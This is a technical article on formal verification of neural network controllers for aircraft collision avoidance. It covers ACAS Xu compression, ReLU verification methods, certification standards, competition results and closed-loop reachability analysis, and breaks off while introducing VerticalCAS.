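# Verifying neural network controllers in aviation: from proofs about a scenario to assurance of a whole system

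## Learned aircraft controllers and the safety standards they face

A neural network controller is flight software that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. It takes in measurements, such as the distance and heading of a nearby aircraft, and outputs a command or an advisory for the pilot. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that its outputs have a stated property, for instance that it always issues an alert when another aircraft is close. Researchers began verifying networks of useful size around 2017, and a collision avoidance network was among their first test cases. Aviation authorities, however, approve a whole aircraft function for all the conditions it will meet in service.

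The most studied learned controller is a neural network that replaces the huge lookup table in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for large drones. ACAS Xu uses the table's scores for another aircraft's position to advise the remote pilot to turn or carry on. Other networks command attitude or thrust directly, reading pitch, roll and speed many times a second and setting the control surfaces or the throttle. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, date neural networks in aircraft control to the 1990s, when small networks and a few hundred training examples were enough. A network can also steer from camera images, for example by estimating how far the aircraft has drifted from the taxiway centerline. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reviewed 70 articles and found that work on autonomous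 landing and taxiing often relies on convolutional networks, which suit images. Camera input makes proof much harder because nobody can write down the set of all images of a taxiway, while a collision avoidance network receives only a handful of numbers with known ranges.

### From lookup table to network

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which runs on hand-written if-then rules. As Katz, Moss and colleagues recount in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), those rules became hard to maintain. Denser traffic brought more nuisance alerts, and any change to the logic could shift the collision risk in ways that engineers struggled to predict. The successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. ACAS Xa serves large crewed aircraft and advises climbs and descents, while ACAS Xo handles special operations such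 as approaches to parallel runways. ACAS Xu, for large drones, also advises turns, as does ACAS sXu, for small drones. According to the *FAA Status Report* (2026) from RTCA, the American body that publishes avionics standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the 2020 standard for ACAS Xu in an equipment specification signed in February 2026. The standard for ACAS Xr, which will serve helicopters, is still in draft.

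Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of states and estimate how likely each state is to follow another under each advisory. They also set penalties: a large one for a collision, smaller ones for issuing an alert or reversing it. Then they work backwards in time from the moment of collision. The score $Q$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is

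$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty) and $P$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. An advisory scores well if it costs little now and leads to states from which good advisories remain. In flight, the software finds the current state and picks the advisory with the best score.

The ACAS Xu table for turn advisories has seven state variables. Five describe the geometry relative to the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system): distance and bearing to the intruder (the aircraft to avoid), relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre, and left or right turns at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second.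 Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Julian and colleagues started from a thinned version with 120 million states and 600 million scores, which still filled more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that existing certified avionics could store a representation smaller than 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Their first network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 megabytes, but it ran fifty times slower than the table. So they trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, reports 50 units per layer for the public benchmark version. The set is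 about a thousand times smaller than the table, and slightly faster because only one network runs for any given state. During training, the team gave the heaviest penalties to errors that could change which advisory ranked first. This asymmetric penalty preserved 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories, compared with only 72 to 74 percent for an ordinary squared-error penalty.

The team then simulated 10 million encounters and counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The final networks had 1.45 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, but reversed their advisories slightly more often. An earlier set of networks had 1.85 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, before the team smoothed out a sharp jump in the training scores and adjusted the training targets.

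Despite its good average results, the single large network chose a different advisory from the table in 2 percent of the table's own states. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compressed a prototype ACAS sXu table into 50 networks totaling 792 kilobytes, which differed from the table in 5.6 percent of states. Evidence gathered for a table therefore does not carry over to its compressed version. Katz and colleagues still describe neural compression as a line of research, and they present the table as the ACAS X logic that regulators have accepted.

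### One layer, and the loop around it

These networks consist of layers that all work the same way. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of offsets $b$, and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

The last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. For a unit with weights 2 and −1 and offset −3, inputs of 4 and 1 give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −2, which becomes 0. The final layer has no ReLU and outputs five scores, one for each advisory.

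Apart from its ReLUs, such a network is plain linear arithmetic, which standard solvers handle easily. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the activation functions make verification difficult, because each unit is either on or off and a solver may have to consider both cases. Six layers of 45 units contain 270 ReLUs, which allow up to $2^{270}$ on/off combinations, a number with 82 digits. Most of these combinations never occur for any real input, and much of the work of verification is ruling them out many at a time.

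A network on its own moves nothing. To ask whether an aircraft stays safe, engineers need a plant model, meaning equations that stand for the aircraft, the pilot's response and the other traffic. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use a simple one for two aircraft at the same altitude. Each aircraft has position $(x, y)$, constant speed $v$, heading $\psi$ and turn rate $u$:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = u$$

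The closed loop joins this model to the controller. The system first obtains the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, along with both aircraft's speeds. The software scales these five numbers, selects the network that matches the previous advisory, runs it and takes the advisory with the best score. It then holds that command for two seconds while both aircraft move, so a strong left advisory turns the ownship by six degrees. The new positions become the next input, and the cycle repeats. The two-second interval is a compromise, because very frequent updates could make the advisories flip back and forth and very rare ones could come too late.

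In a feedback loop, safety depends on the whole sequence of advisories. A poor advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it, while a series of advisories that each look sensible can still end in a collision. An open-loop property, meaning a property of the network alone, can therefore hold when the aircraft is in danger or fail when it is safe.

### Testing and proof

Engineers test a network by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Ten million simulated encounters cover only ten million paths through a continuous space of possible encounters, so the network's behavior between those paths remains unexamined. Julian and colleagues concede that their own simulations cannot guarantee correct behavior in all possible states.

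A formal proof covers every input in a stated set. Katz and colleagues give an example of a property one might prove: whenever both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below, the network recommends going up. Engineers give a solver the network's equations, the set of inputs and the negation of the property, and the solver searches for an input that satisfies all three. If it finds one, engineers can replay and study that violation. If none exists, the property holds for the whole set. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of this type for ReLU networks and tested it on the prototype ACAS Xu networks. The solver puts off deciding whether each unit is on or off until the answer matters, which often lets it skip that decision for most units.

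The guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the proof. If the proof assumes level flight, it does not cover an intruder that climbs. A closed-loop proof applies to the aircraft modeled in the equations, and a real aircraft may turn more slowly than the model.

A verification tool is **sound** if every property it reports as proved does hold. It is **complete** if, given enough time and memory, it either proves or finds a genuine counterexample to every property of the kind it accepts. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the Reluplex procedure as both sound and complete, but completeness means that its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

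Many faster tools give up completeness by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, a tool that bounds the two terms of $x - x$ separately gets a range from −1 to 1, although the true answer is always 0. Such a tool proves safety when the whole computed range is safe, but it must return "unknown" when part of the range is unsafe, because the outputs in that part may be impossible. For an aircraft, unsoundness is a much worse defect than incompleteness, because an unsound tool can produce a false proof, while an incomplete one takes up engineers' time. Even a method that is sound in theory can lose soundness when implemented, because a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Reluplex does, rounds its numbers.

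### Failure categories and traceable code

Aviation had demanding safety standards long before anyone proposed a learned controller. The FAA's guidance for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by their effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each category except the one below minor, which covers conditions with no effect on safety.

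| Category | Effect | Probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

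*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, explains the reasoning behind the last figure. It starts from a target of one catastrophic accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If an airplane has about 100 different failure conditions that could cause such an accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. It treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgment, so meeting them is evidence of compliance but may not be sufficient.

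The world's jet airliners fly a little over 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues. An event at the catastrophic limit would therefore occur about once in 13 years across the fleet. No flight test program can measure a rate that low. Simulation is cheaper, but if a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a probability of one in a billion per encounter, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters, unless engineers oversample dangerous encounters and correct for the bias. Even then, the estimate depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

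A failure rate per hour suits a valve that wears out, but not a design mistake, which is present from the first flight and causes a failure only when a particular situation exposes it. Engineers could find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems and points instead to development assurance, a planned process for finding and removing errors that grows stricter as the possible consequences get worse. For software, design assurance levels set how strict the process is, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Luettig and colleagues place emergency lighting at level A and ordinary cabin lighting at level D.

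At the level of the aircraft and its systems, the process follows *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), from the engineering society SAE. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognizes the previous edition as an acceptable method. Engineers define what the aircraft must do, assess what could go wrong, and assign requirements to individual systems, then to hardware and software items. They check that the requirements are the right ones, which the standard calls validation, and that the design meets them, which it calls verification. The software then follows DO-178C. Programmers refine each requirement until they can write code from it, and they keep a record that links the code to the requirement and to the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code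 that no requirement calls for.

Training breaks these links, because an optimization program sets thousands of weights together to fit the data, and no engineer can name the requirement that a given weight serves. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, draws on their experience at two helicopter makers and an avionics company to explain that the intended behavior is defined partly by the training examples instead of by written requirements. Test coverage also becomes less informative. Programmers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and treat any code left out as a warning sign. In a neural network every input passes through every unit, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

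Formal proof deals with the network's behavior directly and does not require anyone to interpret the weights, so it looks like a natural replacement. But existing proofs are narrower than the approval an authority gives. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who proved ten kinds of encounter safe, write that they did not intend their cases to cover every possible state. Their networks receive exact positions, whereas the ACAS Xu software in flight weighs several possible positions because its sensors are imperfect. Their simulated ownship also obeys each advisory at once, but a remote pilot takes time to react. Because such proofs cover only some situations, and only in a model, it is unclear how much engineers can conclude from them about the aircraft.

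## Properties of the network on its own

An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network. It consists of a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and it holds if every input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$:

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

Here $N$ stands for the network. A single input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$ is a counterexample and refutes the property.

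For ACAS Xu, $X$ is usually a box, with a range for each of the five inputs, and $Y$ is a condition on the five scores. The prototype networks output costs, so the lowest score wins, whereas in the table's formula the highest did. *Reluplex* defines ten properties of this kind, which researchers still use as a standard test. Three of them show the format:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 5 |
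|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 |
| Bearing of intruder (radians) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Relative heading (radians) | any | at least 3.10 | −3.1416 to −3.1366 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | 100 to 400 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | at most 60 | at least 960 | 0 to 400 |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "strong right" has the lowest score |
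| Networks | all 45 | 42 | 1 |

Angles are measured counterclockwise, so a positive bearing puts the intruder on the left. Property 3 describes an intruder within about 3 degrees of dead ahead that is flying almost straight at the ownship. It excludes the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost, presumably because an alert would be premature there. Property 1 is weaker than it looks because it only caps the score of "clear of conflict" (lower is better) and does not require the network to choose that advisory.

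### Required advisories, robustness and agreement with the table

Properties 3 and 5 specify which advisory the network must or must not give, so whoever writes them has to know the right answer in advance, and can get it wrong. Property 2 covers the same distant, slow intruder as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The developers then judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, by contrast, the counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. A counterexample proves only that the network and the property conflict, so an engineer still has to work out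 which one is wrong.

Local robustness avoids the need for a known right answer. A network is locally robust at a point $x$ if no small change to the inputs alters the advisory:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \delta \text{ for every input } i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{advisory}(x') = \text{advisory}(x)$$

*Reluplex* reports this check for five points of one ACAS Xu network and five values of $\delta$. At one point, changes of up to 0.025 never altered the advisory, but changes of up to 0.05 could. At another, the network was robust even for $\delta = 0.1$. That proof took four hours, versus six seconds for $\delta = 0.01$, because a bigger box leaves more units undecided between on and off. Robustness does not show that the advisory is correct, since a network passes if it gives the same wrong advisory throughout a neighborhood. Even a perfect network fails at some points, because the advisory has to change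 somewhere.

When a network compresses a table, the table itself is a better reference. Irfan and colleagues combined robustness with agreement in their study of the ACAS sXu prototype. They grouped neighboring grid points with the same table advisory into boxes and checked whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in each box. When it did not, they cut the box into four and tried again, stopping when the pieces were about 5 percent as wide as each input's full range. For each network, they reported the share of the tested volume in which they could prove agreement.

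The median share was 99.66 percent, and 41 of the 45 tested networks were above 95 percent. The lowest was 67.03 percent, and every network had some counterexamples. The median query took 3 seconds, but the last three boxes needed 96 parallel threads and up to 45 minutes.

These percentages make the networks look somewhat better than they are. The team sampled about 1 percent of the boxes, and the boxes exclude the borders between advisories, where one would expect a network to differ from the table most often. The earlier figure of 5.6 percent disagreement includes those borders because it covers all of the table's states.

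Checking grid points takes much less computation than checking boxes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran their networks at every grid point of two simplified collision avoidance tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The best designs represented at least 97 percent of the data correctly, and the stored corrections brought agreement to 100 percent. But this agreement is established only at the grid points, and a real encounter nearly always falls between them. Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the idea that covered the space between the points by using provers on 304,000 boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and only after the aircraft had lost vertical separation.

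Another option is to use the lookup table without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table's decisions in a graph that merges repeated parts. To check a property, the software combines three conditions: the input is in the stated set, the table maps it to a given advisory, and that advisory is not the required one. If no state satisfies all three, the property holds. The method also handles conditions that relate one input to another, such as an intruder slower than the ownship, which separate ranges for each input cannot express.

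### Proving a bound by splitting and by straight lines

A very small network is enough to show how the provers work. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The property to prove is that $y$ is at most 1. It is true, because $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, bounds each unit separately, as in the earlier $x - x$ example. Both units range from 0 to 1, so the computed range for their sum is 0 to 2, and the proof fails. Because the method ignores the connection between the two units, it cannot rule out an output of 2, which would need both units to be 1 together and therefore $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once.

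**Case splitting** restores the connection. If $x$ is at least 0, the second unit is off and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is at most 0, the first unit is off and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Solvers such as Reluplex split cases this way, and so do encodings that pass the network to a general-purpose optimizer with a yes/no variable for each unit. The answers are exact, but the number of on/off combinations grows quickly as units are added.

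**Bound propagation** keeps the connection without splitting. Suppose that a unit's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The ReLU's graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both units, which gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

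The $x$ terms cancel, and one pass proves the property. In a deep network, a tool replaces every undecided unit with such lines and carries them through the layers until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. A linear function over a box reaches its worst case at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one.

Straight lines are not always tight enough. Take a second small network, with the same input range and the output

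$$z = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

This function is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. To prove that $z$ is at most 0.5, a tool needs an upper line for the first unit and, because of the minus sign, a lower line for the second. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line for a ReLU. The best slope here is ¼, which gives

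$$z \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{2}{4}(x - 0.5) = 0.75$$

The bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such a result a false alarm because the tool cannot certify a property that holds.

**Branch and bound** combines the two ideas by computing a bound, splitting the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeating on each part. Here one split at $x = 0$ is enough. For $x \le 0$, both units are off, so $z = 0$. For $x \ge 0$, the first unit is on and equals $x$ exactly. A slope of ½ for the second unit then gives $z \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$, which completes the proof. Splitting helps because it fixes some units as on or off and shortens the ranges over which the remaining lines have to fit.

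The leading tool of this type is α,β-CROWN. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, which the tool tunes to get the tightest bound. The β part feeds the consequences of each split back into the bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once. Older exact solvers make little use of such hardware.

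For ACAS Xu, a tool bounds the differences between scores. To prove property 5, it shows that each of the four other scores minus the score for "strong right" stays positive. Bounding each score separately would lose the connection between them, as the intervals did above. Property 3 is more permissive, because any of the other four advisories may score lower than "clear of conflict", and which one does may vary across the box. The tool can therefore verify a part of the box by showing that one advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict" throughout it.

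A verifier has to balance the time it spends on each bound against the number of parts it splits a problem into. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses curved constraints instead of straight lines and verified properties 1, 3 and 4 on every network to which they apply. Its methods took 8 to 258 seconds on average for each output bound, while three existing tools took between 0.16 and 5.9 seconds for a whole network. Methods this slow are rarely practical for a tool that splits a problem into thousands of parts.

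### What NP-completeness rules out

*Reluplex* proves that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network.

To prove hardness, the paper turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three true/false variables or their negations, and the problem is to make every clause true at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

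$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Negation is $1 - q$. The network adds the results for all $n$ clauses, and the question is whether any input produces the output $n$. Extra units force each input to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

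So unless P equals NP, no tool can settle every property of every ReLU network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out tools that are fast on the networks engineers build, or incomplete tools that are always fast but sometimes return "unknown". The networks in the proof also need one input for each variable in the formula, whereas an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, few enough for a tool to split the input space itself.

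Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas are not necessarily hard to verify in practice. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, includes 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The tools would presumably still fail on larger or more carefully chosen formulas.

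### From days to seconds

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex handled networks with 300 units by adapting the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial solution that violates some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It fixes a mismatch like any other violation, and splits the problem into an "on" and an "off" case only when the same ReLU has needed five fixes.

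After each repair, Reluplex also tightens the ranges of related variables, which often shows that other units can only be on or only off. Splitting about a tenth of the units into on and off cases was often enough to settle the rest. In a trial of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved them all, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none.

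The ten ACAS Xu properties took far longer. The times below are totals over the networks that the solver finished.

| | Situation and requirement | Verdict in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: low cost for "clear of conflict" | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 8 |
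| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated | 11 |
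| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved | 6 |

Altogether this came to about ten days of computing. Property 7 was so difficult because its box covers almost the entire input space.

VNN-COMP now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each of these 186 problems has a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, including property 7. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for property 1 on each network, not counting start-up. The total for all 45 was a little over a minute, whereas Reluplex took 110 hours for the 41 it finished. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain.

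Splitting accounts for much of the rest. The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. Vibecheck is a newcomer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months, and it came second overall in 2026 without a single incorrect result.

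The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about small pixel changes to individual pictures for an image classifier with 138 million parameters (an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000). PyRAT solved only 8 of 80 problems about the stability of a simulated quadrotor whose network has 275 parameters. The best score was 38 on a set of 60 image-classifier problems, chosen to include some that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve. Difficulty depends heavily on how many units remain undecided across the input set and how tight a bound is needed to prove the property.

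Ladner and colleagues also introduced a benchmark of 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu. Each compares two runs of the same network and requires the larger input to give the larger output. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Networks that satisfy most of the original ten properties can evidently still violate other requirements that sound reasonable.

### A network that passes and still collides

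A network can fail an open-loop property without being dangerous. Irfan and colleagues put their imperfectly robust networks into a simple model of two aircraft at fixed speeds, with an intruder that never turns. They proved that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation. When the researchers allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary by 0.2 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 475 feet, below the 500-foot NMAC limit.

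Satisfying all ten properties does not guarantee safety either. For example, when two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second, only property 3 applies, and only while they are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart. A network could advise "clear of conflict" until they are 1,800 feet apart without violating any property. At that point the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn would move the ownship about 20 feet sideways. If the network runs once every two seconds, the aircraft get 3,880 feet closer between runs, so they can cross the 300-foot band between runs without any property ever requiring an alert.

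Property 5 applies even later. It requires "strong right" when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and vertical separation has been lost, by which time the NMAC has already happened. Property 3 does not specify which way to turn, so a network could satisfy it by advising left and right alternately, and the aircraft would make no progress either way. Each of the ten properties constrains one output at one moment, and none covers where the aircraft will be when the network runs again.

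## Proofs about one scenario: the closed loop over a limited time

A scenario proof deals with where the aircraft goes, which open-loop properties leave out. It shows that the closed loop, starting anywhere in a stated set of states, stays out of danger for a stated time. Let $R_t$ be the reachable set, meaning all states the closed loop can be in at time $t$. With $E$ for the unsafe states and $T$ for the time limit, the property is

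$$R_t \cap E = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le T$$

For two aircraft at the same altitude, a state consists of their positions, headings and speeds, plus the current advisory. $E$ contains every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart.

This problem is harder in principle than checking a network alone. Given enough time, a complete tool can settle any of the open-loop properties of a ReLU network. But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the closed-loop problem is undecidable when the plant model is nonlinear, so no algorithm can settle every case. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation of $R_t$ and check whether it touches $E$.

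### Pushing a set of states around the loop

Engineers call this method reachability analysis. Clavière and colleagues applied it to the ACAS Xu networks, using a model in which the controller runs once a second and each advisory takes effect one second after the measurement behind it. One pass around the loop has five steps:

1. Take a box of aircraft states, with a range for each variable, and the advisory now in force.
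2. Solve the plant model for the whole box over one second. This gives one box that contains every state during that second, and a tighter box for the moment it ends.
3. Check the box for the whole second against the unsafe set.
4. Convert the box from step 1 into ranges for the network's inputs and bound the five scores, as for an open-loop property. Keep every advisory that could come out best.
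5. Pair each of these advisories with the box for the end of the second, and start again.

Soundness follows by induction. The first box contains every starting state. If the computed set contains every reachable state at one step, and each operation only adds states, then the next computed set contains every reachable state at the next step.

Step 3 matters because an aircraft can enter and leave the unsafe set between two runs of the controller, and a method that checks positions only when the controller runs can miss the violation.

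If the computed set does not overlap the unsafe set, the scenario is proved safe. If the sets overlap, the result is "unknown". *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) stresses that this result carries no information. To refute a property, a tool has to find an actual path into the unsafe set. Some tools run simulations from random starting points, then recompute any violating path with reachability analysis because ordinary simulations contain rounding errors.

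Advisories, unlike smooth commands, can multiply the boxes a tool has to track. When a box lies across the border between two advisories, the tool has to follow both. With five possible advisories, one box could become $5^{20}$ boxes (about 95 trillion) after 20 steps. Clavière and colleagues keep the number down to five by merging the closest boxes that share an advisory, though this makes the result looser. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues record which set of states goes with which advisory, so their software never tries impossible combinations. In their example, with two possible advisories at every step, this reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

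### Why the computed set grows

Errors accumulate because each step's output is the next step's input. Suppose that $x$ is an aircraft's deviation from its intended altitude, and that at each step the controller orders a correction $u = -x/2$:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u$$

The true deviation halves at every step. But a tool that stores $x$ and $u$ as separate ranges doesn't track how $u$ depends on $x$. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the computed range for the sum is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true deviation is at most 0.001, but the computed range reaches 58 in each direction, so the proof fails even though the controller works.

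More advanced tools keep the connection by describing every quantity as a function of the same starting variables, so that $x + u$ becomes $x - x/2$ and the terms cancel correctly. Star sets use linear functions and linear constraints, Taylor models use a polynomial plus a range for the remaining error, and polynomial zonotopes also use polynomials. The network itself can loosen the bounds too. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that error builds up from layer to layer when each layer is independently replaced with straight-line bounds. Working backwards from the output often gives much tighter bounds, because the tool can take the later layers into account.

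Even these descriptions lose precision when the set is wide. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the center of the set, and for some functions it gets worse away from the center no matter how many terms it has. Xie and Alanwar give the example of $1/(1+25x^2)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range. They also fit a Chebyshev polynomial to the whole interval, and its enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

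The other remedy is to split the starting set and analyze each part separately. In the altitude example, four equal parts reduce the computed range after one step from ±1.5 to ±0.75, against a true range of ±0.5. A smaller part is also more likely to lead to a single advisory. But the computed range of each part still grows by half at every step, so splitting only delays the problem. Keeping every range narrower than 0.1 after ten steps would take more than 1,150 parts. If several variables are split, the total number of parts is the product of the numbers for each variable.

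Training can make a controller easier to verify. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers that steer a simple robot past an obstacle, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of them. The verification tool CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

### An encounter decided by a few feet

The report by Sasaki and colleagues covers ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyze closed loops. In 2026 four tools took part in the neural network category, which had 12 test problems. One of them, VerticalCAS, is a simplified relative of ACAS X that advises climbs and descents. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with five hidden layers of 20 units. Besides "clear of conflict", the advisories include "do not descend", "climb at 1,500 feet per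 minute or more" and stronger versions for use when an earlier advisory is not enough. (Sasaki and colleagues print these rates in feet per second, which would be supersonic.)

The plant model tracks the ownship's height above the intruder, $d$, and its climb rate, $v$. If the pilot accelerates upwards at $a$, then one second later

$$d_{\text{next}} = d + v + \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v_{\text{next}} = v + a$$

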